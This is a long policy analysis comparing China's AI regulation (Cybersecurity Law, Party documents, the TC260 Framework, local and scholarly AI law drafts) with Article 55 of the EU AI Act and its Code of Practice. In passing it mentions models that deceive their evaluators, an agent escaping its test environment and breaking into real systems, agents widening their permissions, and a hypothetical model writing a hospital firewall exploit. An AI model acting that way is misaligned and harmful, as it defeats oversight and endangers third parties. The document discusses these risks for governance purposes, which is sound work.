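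Article 29 imposes penalties even if no harm results, including up to 15 days' detention for the managers responsible. It covers programs "specifically used" for intrusion and similar acts, which excludes most general-purpose models but could include a version trained and sold for hacking. It also prohibits helping someone whom the developer knows to be attacking networks. Officials would have a good case if the laboratory saw a customer planning to break into a network and kept the account open, but a general awareness that some customers might misuse the model would not be enough.

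That leaves Article 58, which lets provincial or national officials summon the company's head when they find that a network has "relatively significant security risks". The company must then make the changes they require, although the law sets no specific fine for disobeying. This is the quickest way to intervene before an attack, but officials would first have to learn of the test result. They would also have to treat the danger to other people's networks as a risk in the developer's own network, which Article 20 might help them do.

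If a criminal then used the model against a real hospital, the criminal would clearly have broken Article 29. The laboratory could face one of the larger fines if it had ignored an order or let someone steal the weights through poor security. If it had protected its own network and knew nothing of the criminal's plans, regulators could rely only on the disputed reading of Article 24. They might find it easier to fine the hospital, because Article 23 plainly required it to protect its network.

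## Communist Party documents as a source of direction

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law gives "the state" the task of strengthening AI risk monitoring but sets no consequence for officials who fail to act. The Chinese Communist Party has given officials much the same task in documents that are not law. Officials who ignore these documents may miss a promotion, so the documents can influence a ministry more than the statute does.

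### How a Party decision reaches a regulator

The Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior Party members, called for AI safety supervision in its *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024). At the end, the resolution makes Party committees at every level, including the groups of leading Party members inside ministries, responsible for carrying out its decisions. For each reform, officials are to set tasks and a timeline and put a department in charge, and inspectors are to check progress on major reforms. The Party also wants to demote officials, not just promote them, and to replace those who no longer suit their posts.

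The CAC is partly a Party body. It shares its staff with the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and its website displays both names. When the Party's leaders set a priority for cyberspace, the regulator therefore receives it as an instruction from its own superiors.

A Party decision gives the regulator no new legal power over companies, because it is neither a law nor a State Council text. Officials who want to act on one have to find the power elsewhere or use the discretion they already have, for example over filings.

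Officials respond most visibly when a superior can count the results. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant at Trivium China, wrote in DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone needed the computing power. No statute ordered them to build, and the central government has since had to restrain them. The Party's documents on AI safety contain no comparable numerical target, so a superior has more difficulty telling whether an official has done enough.

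### The decision of July 2024

According to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the Central Committee's decision contains about 300 reform measures, to be completed by 2029. Half a sentence of the decision is about AI safety. In the official English version, the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like ordinary regulation.

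The clause appears in a passage on natural disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. Sheehan infers that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, not offensive content, which they addressed in another section. Official study materials co-edited by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, support this inference. Ng (2024) reports in *AI Policy in China* that these materials group AI safety with public safety and national security and emphasise preventing risks. But Sheehan also found an official explainer that focused on jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a *People's Daily* article that called for research on the safety of large models. An official could not have told from these documents which risk to address first.

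PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, reported that individual ministries and Party institutions were filling in the details the Party had left open. TC260 published version 1.0 of the Framework seven weeks after the decision, but cited the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, not the decision, as its reason for writing it. In January 2025, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences were still proposing aims, a structure and tools for the new system (Zhang and Li, 2025, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*).

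A month later China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Sheehan had suggested in 2024 that a new institution of this kind would be a strong sign that the Party had frontier risks in mind. The association is some evidence of that, though it is also useful in diplomacy.

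### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo, the smaller group of leaders at the top of the Party, holds a study session roughly every six weeks, where an expert lectures and Xi speaks. The session of 25 April 2025 was its first on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He wanted officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical criteria, and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These remarks are in the fifth of six paragraphs on the speech, after those on basic research, chips, data and financial support.

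Specialists disagreed about how much this meant. In DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought such concrete instructions signalled imminent regulatory action. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI also noticed the stronger language, but pointed out that standards bodies already had detailed work plans, so Xi's words might not speed anything up. Helen Toner of CSET found the account very similar to earlier Party statements, with no mention of large language models or agents. But ChinaTalk thought it echoed papers that the new safety association had distributed in Paris that February, which proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

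The emergency response centre CNCERT-CC organised version 2.0 of the Framework that September, and the legislature's Standing Committee adopted Article 20 in October. Both texts fit Xi's instructions, but neither put a legal duty on developers. The legislative committee attributed Article 20 to other people's suggestions, so it is unclear how far Xi's speech led to the two texts.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

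The National People's Congress approved the plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026, after the Party's Central Committee had settled its main points. The *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* opens by describing the plan as based on the Party's recommendations. The plan is meant to explain the state's strategic intentions, set priorities for government work and guide everyone else. In an earlier speech, Xi called studying and carrying out the results of the Party meeting a "major political task" for the whole Party and country. Education officials in Beijing received that speech as study material in 机关党委's *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026).

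The 15th Five-Year Plan is the first five-year plan to cover AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The planners want a system for managing AI risks over the whole life cycle, and better safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as 傅新皓, 常乐 and 苏红 (2026) report in *智能之治*. This goes further than Xi's 2025 wording, because a life cycle begins with design and training. A regulator could cite the plan to justify examining a model before release.

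Other parts of the plan, however, promote AI development. Martin Chorzempa, an economist in the 2026 DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The forum's contributors mostly discuss computing power, chips and the spread of AI through industry. The planners also encourage researchers to explore ways of developing general-purpose AI.

The planners favour "trigger-based regulation" for new industries. As the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explained in the same forum, regulators let a technology develop and intervene quickly once concrete risks appear. This may work well for a chatbot that gives poor financial advice, but it is much less suitable for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because the first visible sign of trouble could be an outbreak.

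Two central bodies have since explained what they will do under the plan. On 26 August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, presented four priorities for AI, the fourth of which was safety, according to the Beijing news site 千龙网. The ministry will monitor risks, share information about them and run a database of vulnerabilities in AI products. It will also support research on deepfake detection, the protection of models and value alignment, which means getting a model to act on human values. These are concrete tasks for a named ministry, and the alignment research could help with loss of control. But the database would probably not cover a model's ability to break into other people's networks.

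The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, set out its own priorities in November. According to state television, they begin with using AI for dangerous or tedious work such as mining, and end with improving governance rules and the regulatory environment. The agency did not mention tests of dangerous capabilities.

### The four "questions of the times"

TC260 says in the preface to version 3.0 of the Framework that one of its aims is to find the right answers to AI's four "questions of the times" (时代之问). It does not list the questions or explain who asked them.

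The questions come from a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, that Xi gave as president at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026). He asked how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with ethical challenges, and how everyone can benefit from AI while divides widen. The official translators wrote "questions posed by our times", so a reader of the English texts could easily miss the connection.

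Besides this phrase, TC260 took several passages of the Framework almost word for word from the Chinese text of the speech.

| What Xi said in July | Where TC260 used it in September |
|---|---|
| AI innovation is in an unprecedentedly active period, with great opportunities and challenges for governance | Opening sentence of the preface |
| Strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable | Guiding principle in the preface |
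| Coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards to reach a global framework soon | Principle on openness and cooperation |
| Build systems of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI under human control | Principle on preventing loss of control |

The wording that the Framework shares with the speech suggests that the drafters revised their text to fit the speech. The two-month gap between the two is much weaker evidence, because TC260 publishes the Framework every September. The drafters probably had to revise it, since a committee under the CAC could hardly publish AI safety principles that ignored what the president had just said on the subject.

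Experts and officials had themselves supplied some of the wording that Xi later repeated with more authority. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Sheehan. Xi adopted the idea in the Global AI Governance Initiative two years later and repeated it in Shanghai. Wagner and Zhou found mechanisms similar to Xi's monitoring and emergency systems in the committee's 2021 text and in the national emergency plan of February 2025.

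The sentences borrowed from Xi's speech are in the preface and the principles. Some of the most useful new parts of version 3.0 cover AI agents and models that deceive their evaluators, which Xi did not mention. The speech seems to have determined how TC260 framed the document, while the drafters took the technical content from other sources.

### Orders or permission

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes Politburo study sessions as a way for Xi Jinping to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. On one reading of the documents, these signals work much like orders. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) answers to the Party, its officials depend on the Party for their careers, and companies depend on the CAC for permission to operate. A company therefore has good reason to follow the Party's direction before any rule requires it.

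Chinese companies sometimes act on official priorities before they are formally adopted. Charles Sun of Yale, also in the 2026 forum, reports that the developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese-made chips before the five-year plan was final. But Zhipu had a commercial reason to make its models compatible with domestic hardware, because large public contracts had come to require it in practice. Sun also describes subsidies and procurement preferences that reward companies for using Chinese technology. The Party's safety passages come with no such reward, so the example shows only that companies follow official priorities when they also have a financial reason to.

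The other reading is that the documents leave officials free to choose what to do. The Party wants AI to be both safe and successful, and it consistently writes more about success. Sheehan quotes a saying common among Chinese policy advisers, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. None of the four documents names a company or type of developer that must do anything, or ranks the risks. An official can therefore satisfy the safety passages by removing pornographic chatbots or by funding a research centre.

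The history of GB/T 45654 supports this second reading. Ng reported that the standard's first draft, in May 2024, already left out TC260's earlier warning about self-replication and weapons, and thought the new Framework might indicate how standards bodies would treat such risks later. The final standard came out nine months after the Central Committee's decision and still did not include the warning. If the decision was an order to deal with frontier risks, it did not change the one standard that companies had to satisfy before launch.

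This evidence is not conclusive, because officials may have planned to handle those risks separately. Internal ministry documents would be better evidence, but most are not public. A work plan that gave a named department a deadline for testing frontier models would support the first reading, as would an inspection report that criticised officials for neglecting the subject.

The CAC's use of filing would be easier to observe. Ng pointed out that regulators could ask developers to add an assessment of biological weapons risks to the self-assessment they already submit. If the CAC began to require this after a Party document, without a new law, the Party's direction would have reached companies through officials' discretion. It would be stronger evidence if officials held back a commercially important model because of the assessment's result. Labelling cannot settle the question, because officials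 could pursue labelling without choosing between safety and development.

Companies' own conduct is harder to interpret. Suppose a Chinese developer started testing whether its models could help with cyberattacks a month after Xi's speech. It might be following the Party, but it might also be preparing to sell in Europe or reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened the same month. A developer that had no foreign business and cited the speech in its internal instructions would be much better evidence of the Party's influence.

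## The national AI law that China is preparing

A national AI law could impose duties on developers and penalties for breaching them, which Party documents cannot do. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no national statute specifically on AI, and the government has not published a draft of one. The best evidence of what such a law might contain comes from legislative plans, officials' remarks, local regulations and drafts by law professors.

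### The AI law in the legislative plans

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress each publish a yearly legislative plan. In May 2023, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. Its 2025 plan no longer named a law and referred more loosely to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

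The State Council and the Standing Committee both published their 2026 plans on 11 May. The State Council intends to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation and rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Standing Committee is more cautious. In its plan, quoted in *Legal Daily*'s *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), it tells "relevant parties" to proceed with research and drafting, and says it will deliberate as circumstances allow.

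| Date | Source | Wording on an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans | A draft AI law, to go to the legislature |
| 2025 | State Council plan | Legislation for AI's healthy development |
| 9 March 2026 | Standing Committee's work report | Strengthen legislative research |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation |
| 11 May 2026 | Standing Committee plan | Research and draft, deliberate as circumstances allow |
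| 31 July 2026 | State planning agency | Speed up the AI Law |
| 3 November 2026 | State planning agency | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation |

The government has therefore sounded more eager than the legislature, which would have to pass the law. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026) promised to "formulate" laws on childcare services, Antarctic activities and other subjects, but only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (*People's Daily*, 2026) lists ten bills for the committee's August session, none of them on AI. But the legislature can move quickly once it has a draft. One of those ten bills, on cross-border corruption, first reached the committee in August and became law in early November.

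It is also unclear whether the result will be a law in the strict sense, because the Chinese word for legislation (立法) can include State Council regulations. In its July promise, the planning agency named the "AI Law", at least according to the headline of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), but in November it went back to "legislation". The word "foundational" suggests a law. A regulation would be quicker because the legislature would not have to vote on it, and it could still impose duties and fines on developers.

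### What officials have said about its content

Most of the detail comes from the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, whose main job is economic development. In July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, called for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, repeating the Party's wording. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, was more specific, promising safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI, Caixin reported.

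Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) gives a fuller account of the same press conference. Officials would review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones. Transition periods and official guidance would make compliance easier for companies, and each sector could have its own regulatory sandbox. Developers and operators would need to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

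The remark about disclosure could matter most for frontier models. Existing law probably doesn't require a company to report that its model can break into other people's networks. A duty to disclose "safety risks" could cover this, even if nobody had yet used the model in an attack. The duty's effect would depend heavily on whether companies had to inform a regulator or the public, and how soon. Phoenix's account also leaves unclear whether Wang was describing a planned legal duty or telling companies how to behave.

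The life-cycle standards could require more than disclosure if they set limits that a model had to meet before release. TC260 would be an obvious candidate to write the standards, and it could draw much of their content from the Framework.

Less is known about the legislature's thinking. In April 2026 Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of its Legislative Affairs Commission, published an article on AI legislation in an academic journal. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) interpreted the article as a sign of a "tailored" approach, with some new priorities but no break with earlier policy. Wang based the article on a 2024 speech, so it is weak evidence of what the commission would put in a bill now.

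Two scholars whom *Legal Daily* interviewed in July disagreed somewhat about what the law is for. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thinks China should continue to regulate one field at a time and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi worries that a law trying to cover everything will contain only vague principles. Dai Xin of Peking University would use the law to settle which bodies decide which questions, and by what procedure.

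In a longer version of the interview, Zhi also suggests that algorithm filing, transparency rules and safety assessment should move from departmental rules to a higher legal rank within three to five years. A law could give the CAC clear power to refuse a launch and to impose much larger fines on companies that skip filing. But filing would still not test for dangerous capabilities unless officials also changed the tests.

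### What local regulations are trying out

Local legislatures have moved faster. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022. By mid-October 2026, eight more places had drafts under way, according to *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article from the state-run magazine *Outlook*. Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached the first reading, and Guangzhou was about to begin its third. Hangzhou and Guangdong had consulted the public but not yet held a first reading.

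These regulations are binding within their territory, and a local people's congress can create some fines itself, which makes the regulations a useful trial of national rules. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes self-driving cars and financial AI as fields where China went from local experiments to national standards. The drafters in Jiangsu had no national AI law to follow and borrowed their definition of the AI industry from Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (*Xinhua Daily*, 2026).

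The new drafts mostly follow the approach to risk that Shenzhen and Shanghai chose in 2022. High-risk applications need an assessment beforehand, while the others need only disclosure beforehand and controls afterwards. In grading risk, the drafters now put more weight on how people use a system. They also gather existing national requirements, such as content labels and algorithm filing, into one text. Beyond that, they differ:

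- **Jiangsu** would make providers explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care and finance to the people affected, if they ask.
- **Hangzhou** would make algorithm providers assess the fairness and explainability of their algorithms, and would try out uncertain new technologies in a sandbox.
- **Guangzhou** would prohibit companies from running self-driving or medical systems without an effective way for people to intervene, according to *羊城晚报*'s *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026).
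- **Xiamen** would grade AI by risk but keep supervision "tolerant and prudent", according to *厦门日报*'s *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026).

Guangzhou's rule is the closest of these to the Framework's principle on human control. It would make part of that principle compulsory in two fields where mistakes can kill people. The same list prohibits "causing AI to generate false information", a ban that almost no chatbot would comply with if officials applied it literally.

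Hangzhou's draft could matter more for frontier models, because DeepSeek and Alibaba are based there and both release model weights. It includes a graded safety assessment for open-source AI, which *每日商报*'s *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in China. If developers had to pass the assessment before publishing weights, it would cover releases that the national filing procedure probably misses. But the newspaper presents it alongside incentives for open-source projects, so it may be a voluntary service.

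All these texts are about promoting the AI industry, as their titles show. The *Outlook* article says that recent reports of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training make explainable AI more urgent. But Jiangsu's remedy, explaining a decision to a patient or a borrower, would not help much with an agent that escapes its test environment. The magazine's interviewees also thought that liability, citizens' rights and supervision across regions needed national legislation.

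### Three groups of scholars

Chinese law professors have written several complete drafts of an AI law. None has official status, but officials can borrow from them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) is a discussion that included people from two of the drafting groups. According to a journal's introduction to it, most scholars wanted faster legislation but still disagreed widely about its aims and rules.

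The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its model law in August 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft would create a national AI office and a "negative list" of activities that need a permit, according to *Analyzing an expert proposal for China's artificial intelligence law* (Webster, 2023). Providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, would also have to report on their social responsibility.

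A second group, led by the China University of Political Science and Law, circulated its draft in March 2024. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* notes that the draft sets out when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse of AI. The draft would also require closer supervision of "critical AI" and penalties for companies that do not comply, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

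Zhejiang University published version 1.0 of its draft on 24 September 2026. The drafters had visited more than 20 companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. A second version, published on 7 November, added rules for AI agents.

| Draft | When stricter rules apply | What the company has to do | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Social Sciences, 2023 | The activity is on the negative list | Get a permit | Officials refuse the permit |
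| China University of Political Science and Law, 2024 | The system is "critical AI" | Accept closer supervision | Penalties for non-compliance |
| Zhejiang University, 2026 | The task has a high impact, or the system does not suit it | Assess each version, use and environment | A ban on some uses, and damages for harm |

The 2023 model law is the only one of the three built around licences. It would require them for some development work as well as for finished services, so officials could stop a dangerous project before the model existed. How much power this gave officials would depend on the list of activities that need a licence. If the list included training a model above a certain size, every frontier laboratory in China would need permission, but if it covered only uses such as medical diagnosis, laboratories could still train any model without a licence.

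The term "critical AI" raises the same difficulty. Officials could define it by use, as Chinese law defines critical infrastructure, or by the model's size and ability. Only a definition based on size and ability would reliably cover a powerful model that has no customers yet. The amount of the fine matters less at this stage because the officials who write the bill will choose their own figures.

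Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for digital rule of law, rejects the idea that risk comes from how powerful a machine is. In *Red Star News*'s *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), Sun explains that it comes from a mismatch between three things:

1. **What the system can do.** There are four levels, from helping a person to acting autonomously.
2. **How reliable its judgement is.** This also has four levels. Assessors look at accuracy, at whether it recognises abnormal inputs, and at whether people can take over and keep it within set limits.
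3. **What the task could affect.** The three levels are low, general and high. Tasks that involve life and health, major property or public safety count as high-impact by default.

That makes 48 possible combinations. A system that works continuously but often misses abnormal inputs might be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for running a ventilator. Sun prefers to move a weak system to easier work, so the company would not have to scrap it.

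Sun's theory handles some loss-of-control risks well. An agent that breaks into real systems because it ignores signs that it has left its test environment is very capable but has poor judgement, so it would fail the assessment for almost any important task. The theory handles misuse less well. A very reliable model that finds security flaws for a bank, as the bank asked, would pass the assessment because its ability and judgement suit the task. If someone stole the weights, the same ability and reliability would make the model more dangerous in the thief's hands. The draft bans some uses outright, but a thief would ignore a ban. A duty to protect the weights, or to test for dangerous abilities whatever the intended task, would have to come from another part of the law.

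The assessment is also hard to carry out. Sun acknowledges that the drafters still have to work out how to test a system's judgement, how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how the result should affect liability.

Industry would probably prefer the Zhejiang approach to permits. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, 2026). A permit for frontier training would add another procedure. The case for requiring one is that a fine or lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late, but officials would need tests good enough to tell which projects to refuse.

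### From the Framework's advice on agents to legal duties

The second version of Zhejiang University's proposed AI law shows how a legislature could turn some of the Framework's advice into law. Its rules for agents, as 杨 (2026) describes them in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, deal with several of the same risks as the Framework, although the drafters do not present the proposal as an implementation of it.

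| Risk in version 3.0 of the Framework | Rule in the Zhejiang draft |
|---|---|
| An agent has more access than its task requires | Permissions must not exceed what the task needs |
| Someone steals its credentials | Companies must isolate access credentials |
| It drifts from its goal | It may not widen its powers by reinterpreting the task |
| It calls a tool that an attacker has altered | Companies must verify tools and check important results |

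For actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring money or deleting important data, the draft requires human confirmation in proportion to the risk, or limits that the user set beforehand. Users can pause a task, and the companies involved must then stop further steps within their control. Companies must keep the records needed to investigate serious incidents, and should normally answer a user's request for records within 15 working days.

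If an agent causes a loss, each company that breached a duty would pay according to its fault, its control over the system and its share in causing the damage. This is sensible for the examples that the drafter Li Wenlong gives, such as an agent that pays a bill twice, because the customer knows what went wrong and the loss is easy to calculate. Liability is less useful against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and no customer has lost anything while a dangerous model is still in the laboratory.

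### What to look for in an official draft

The Framework's recommendations on limiting agents' permissions, keeping humans in control of dangerous machinery, managing safety throughout a system's life cycle and reporting incidents could all become legal duties for companies. Risk grading could too, if the law specified what a company must do at each grade. The advice on models that deceive their evaluators would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would need a reliable way to detect the deception. The passages on international consensus and foreign export controls would probably remain policy.

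The first thing to check in a bill is whom each article places a duty on. An article that says "The state shall improve risk monitoring" would repeat the weakness of the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, because it places no duty on developers. "Developers shall test their models and report the results" would create one, and the chapter on penalties should then list that article among those that carry a fine if breached.

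The law's scope matters as much for frontier models. It would have to cover companies that train a model and keep it in-house, and either set a threshold or tell an agency to set one. A threshold based on compute or measured ability would mean officials had decided to regulate models for how powerful they are. A bill that graded only applications, as the local drafts and TC260's draft standard do, would not cover in-house models.

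A short article in the law could make much of the Framework binding. If the law required developers to meet mandatory national standards on AI safety, TC260 could help write those standards, and a company that fell short would break the law. The legislature could also authorise the CAC to make detailed rules on testing, which would settle doubts about the agency's legal grounds for imposing them. Either provision would do more to bind frontier developers than another statement of principle, even if it looked minor beside a chapter on computing power and data.

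## Article 55 of the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already does most of what a Chinese AI law would have to do to bind frontier developers. It puts duties on a defined group of companies, and Article 101 sets fines for neglecting them. But Article 55 describes these duties in only four short points, so companies mostly learn how to meet them from a voluntary Code of Practice.

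### Which models Article 55 covers

The duties fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers established outside the EU. A Chinese laboratory with a large enough model and European customers therefore has the same duties as a Californian one.

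The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to fall into this class. It may have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Or the Commission may designate it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, for example if a very large number of businesses use it.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will be met (Hannes Snellman's copy of the article, *Art. 52 AI Act*). Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this deadline can fall well before training ends. To contest the presumption, a provider must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's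 *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows why the Commission needs the power to designate. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with leading American models of its time. The Commission could designate a model like V3, or change the threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law.

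Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk even if their developers publish the weights. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. China's filing procedure probably does not cover a company that only publishes weights. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. China has published no comparable figure.

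The Act doesn't settle when the duties begin. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, this would let a laboratory keep a powerful model in-house for years without any duties under Article 55. But the article expressly covers risks from the "development" of these models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify the Commission when developing one. Neither would make much sense if the duties started on the day of release. One way to reconcile the texts is that a company must address development risks if it plans to release a model, but has no Article 55 duties for a model never meant for the market.

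### The four duties

In the consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, Article 55 requires a provider to:

1. evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which the testers try to make it do something harmful
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use
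3. keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The duty to mitigate goes furthest, because a company can't meet it by publishing information about a risk. Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, publishes the full test results with a frank account of the danger, and releases the model without safeguards. It might have fully satisfied a disclosure duty, but it would be in breach of Article 55 because the risk is as large as before. Article 55 also doesn't require a provider to publish anything, so a company could reduce the risk, document its work for the AI Office and tell the public very little.

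A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Bad tax advice from a chatbot to one customer would not qualify, even if the customer lost a lot of money.

Article 55 sets no limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation, and it doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity. Its reference to the state of the art does keep the evaluation duty from going out of date, since a test that was good enough in 2025 may be too easy for the models of 2026.

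This year's revision of the Act left these duties in place. The revising law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028. The wording of Article 55 is the same in the consolidated text as in the older version shown in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The official edition also marks no amendment to Articles 51 and 53. The main change for frontier developers is that the AI Office now has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, to supervise AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, so one authority can examine both the model and the chatbot built on it.

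### The Code's procedure, step by step

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that help companies comply. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55.

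The earlier example, in which a laboratory's new model wrote a program to exploit a flaw in a hospital's firewall, shows how that chapter works. Suppose the model is above the EU threshold, and the laboratory has signed the Code and plans to sell access to it in Europe.

The company should already have a **framework**, a document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. The framework sets out when in a model's life the company will run tests, how much risk it will accept and who in the company is responsible. The company sends the AI Office a copy within five business days of adopting the framework and reviews it at least once a year.

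Signatories start by identifying the systemic risks of each model. They must consider four risks, however unlikely they seem: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for the risks they identify. One scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to break into several hospitals at once.

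For the **risk analysis**, the company then studies past incidents and published research, tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers have to try about as hard as a real attacker would. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well, but a company is exempt if it looked early and found nobody qualified, or if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough.

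The company compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For each of the four fixed risks, these are normally tiers based on what a model can do. The lowest tier for cyber offence might be finding flaws that are already public, and the highest might be breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The company chooses the tiers, justifies them, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

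**Mitigation** for this model could mean training it to refuse requests for help with attacks, watching for customers who appear to be planning one, or reserving its strongest abilities for vetted security firms. The laboratory then analyses the risk again with the safeguards in place. It must also protect the weights against theft by outsiders and its own staff, since a thief could remove the model's refusals.

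Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report by the time of release. The report describes the model, documents the steps above and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it provides an interim version. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the Chinese filing procedure is stricter in this respect.

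After releasing a model, the company monitors how people use it and updates the report when the risk changes. Article 55 requires the company to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for this, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
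| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Most of the Code is less exact than this. Unlike GB/T 45654, the standard for Chinese filings, the Code covers weapons and cyberattacks, but it lets each provider set its own pass mark.

### Signing and refusing

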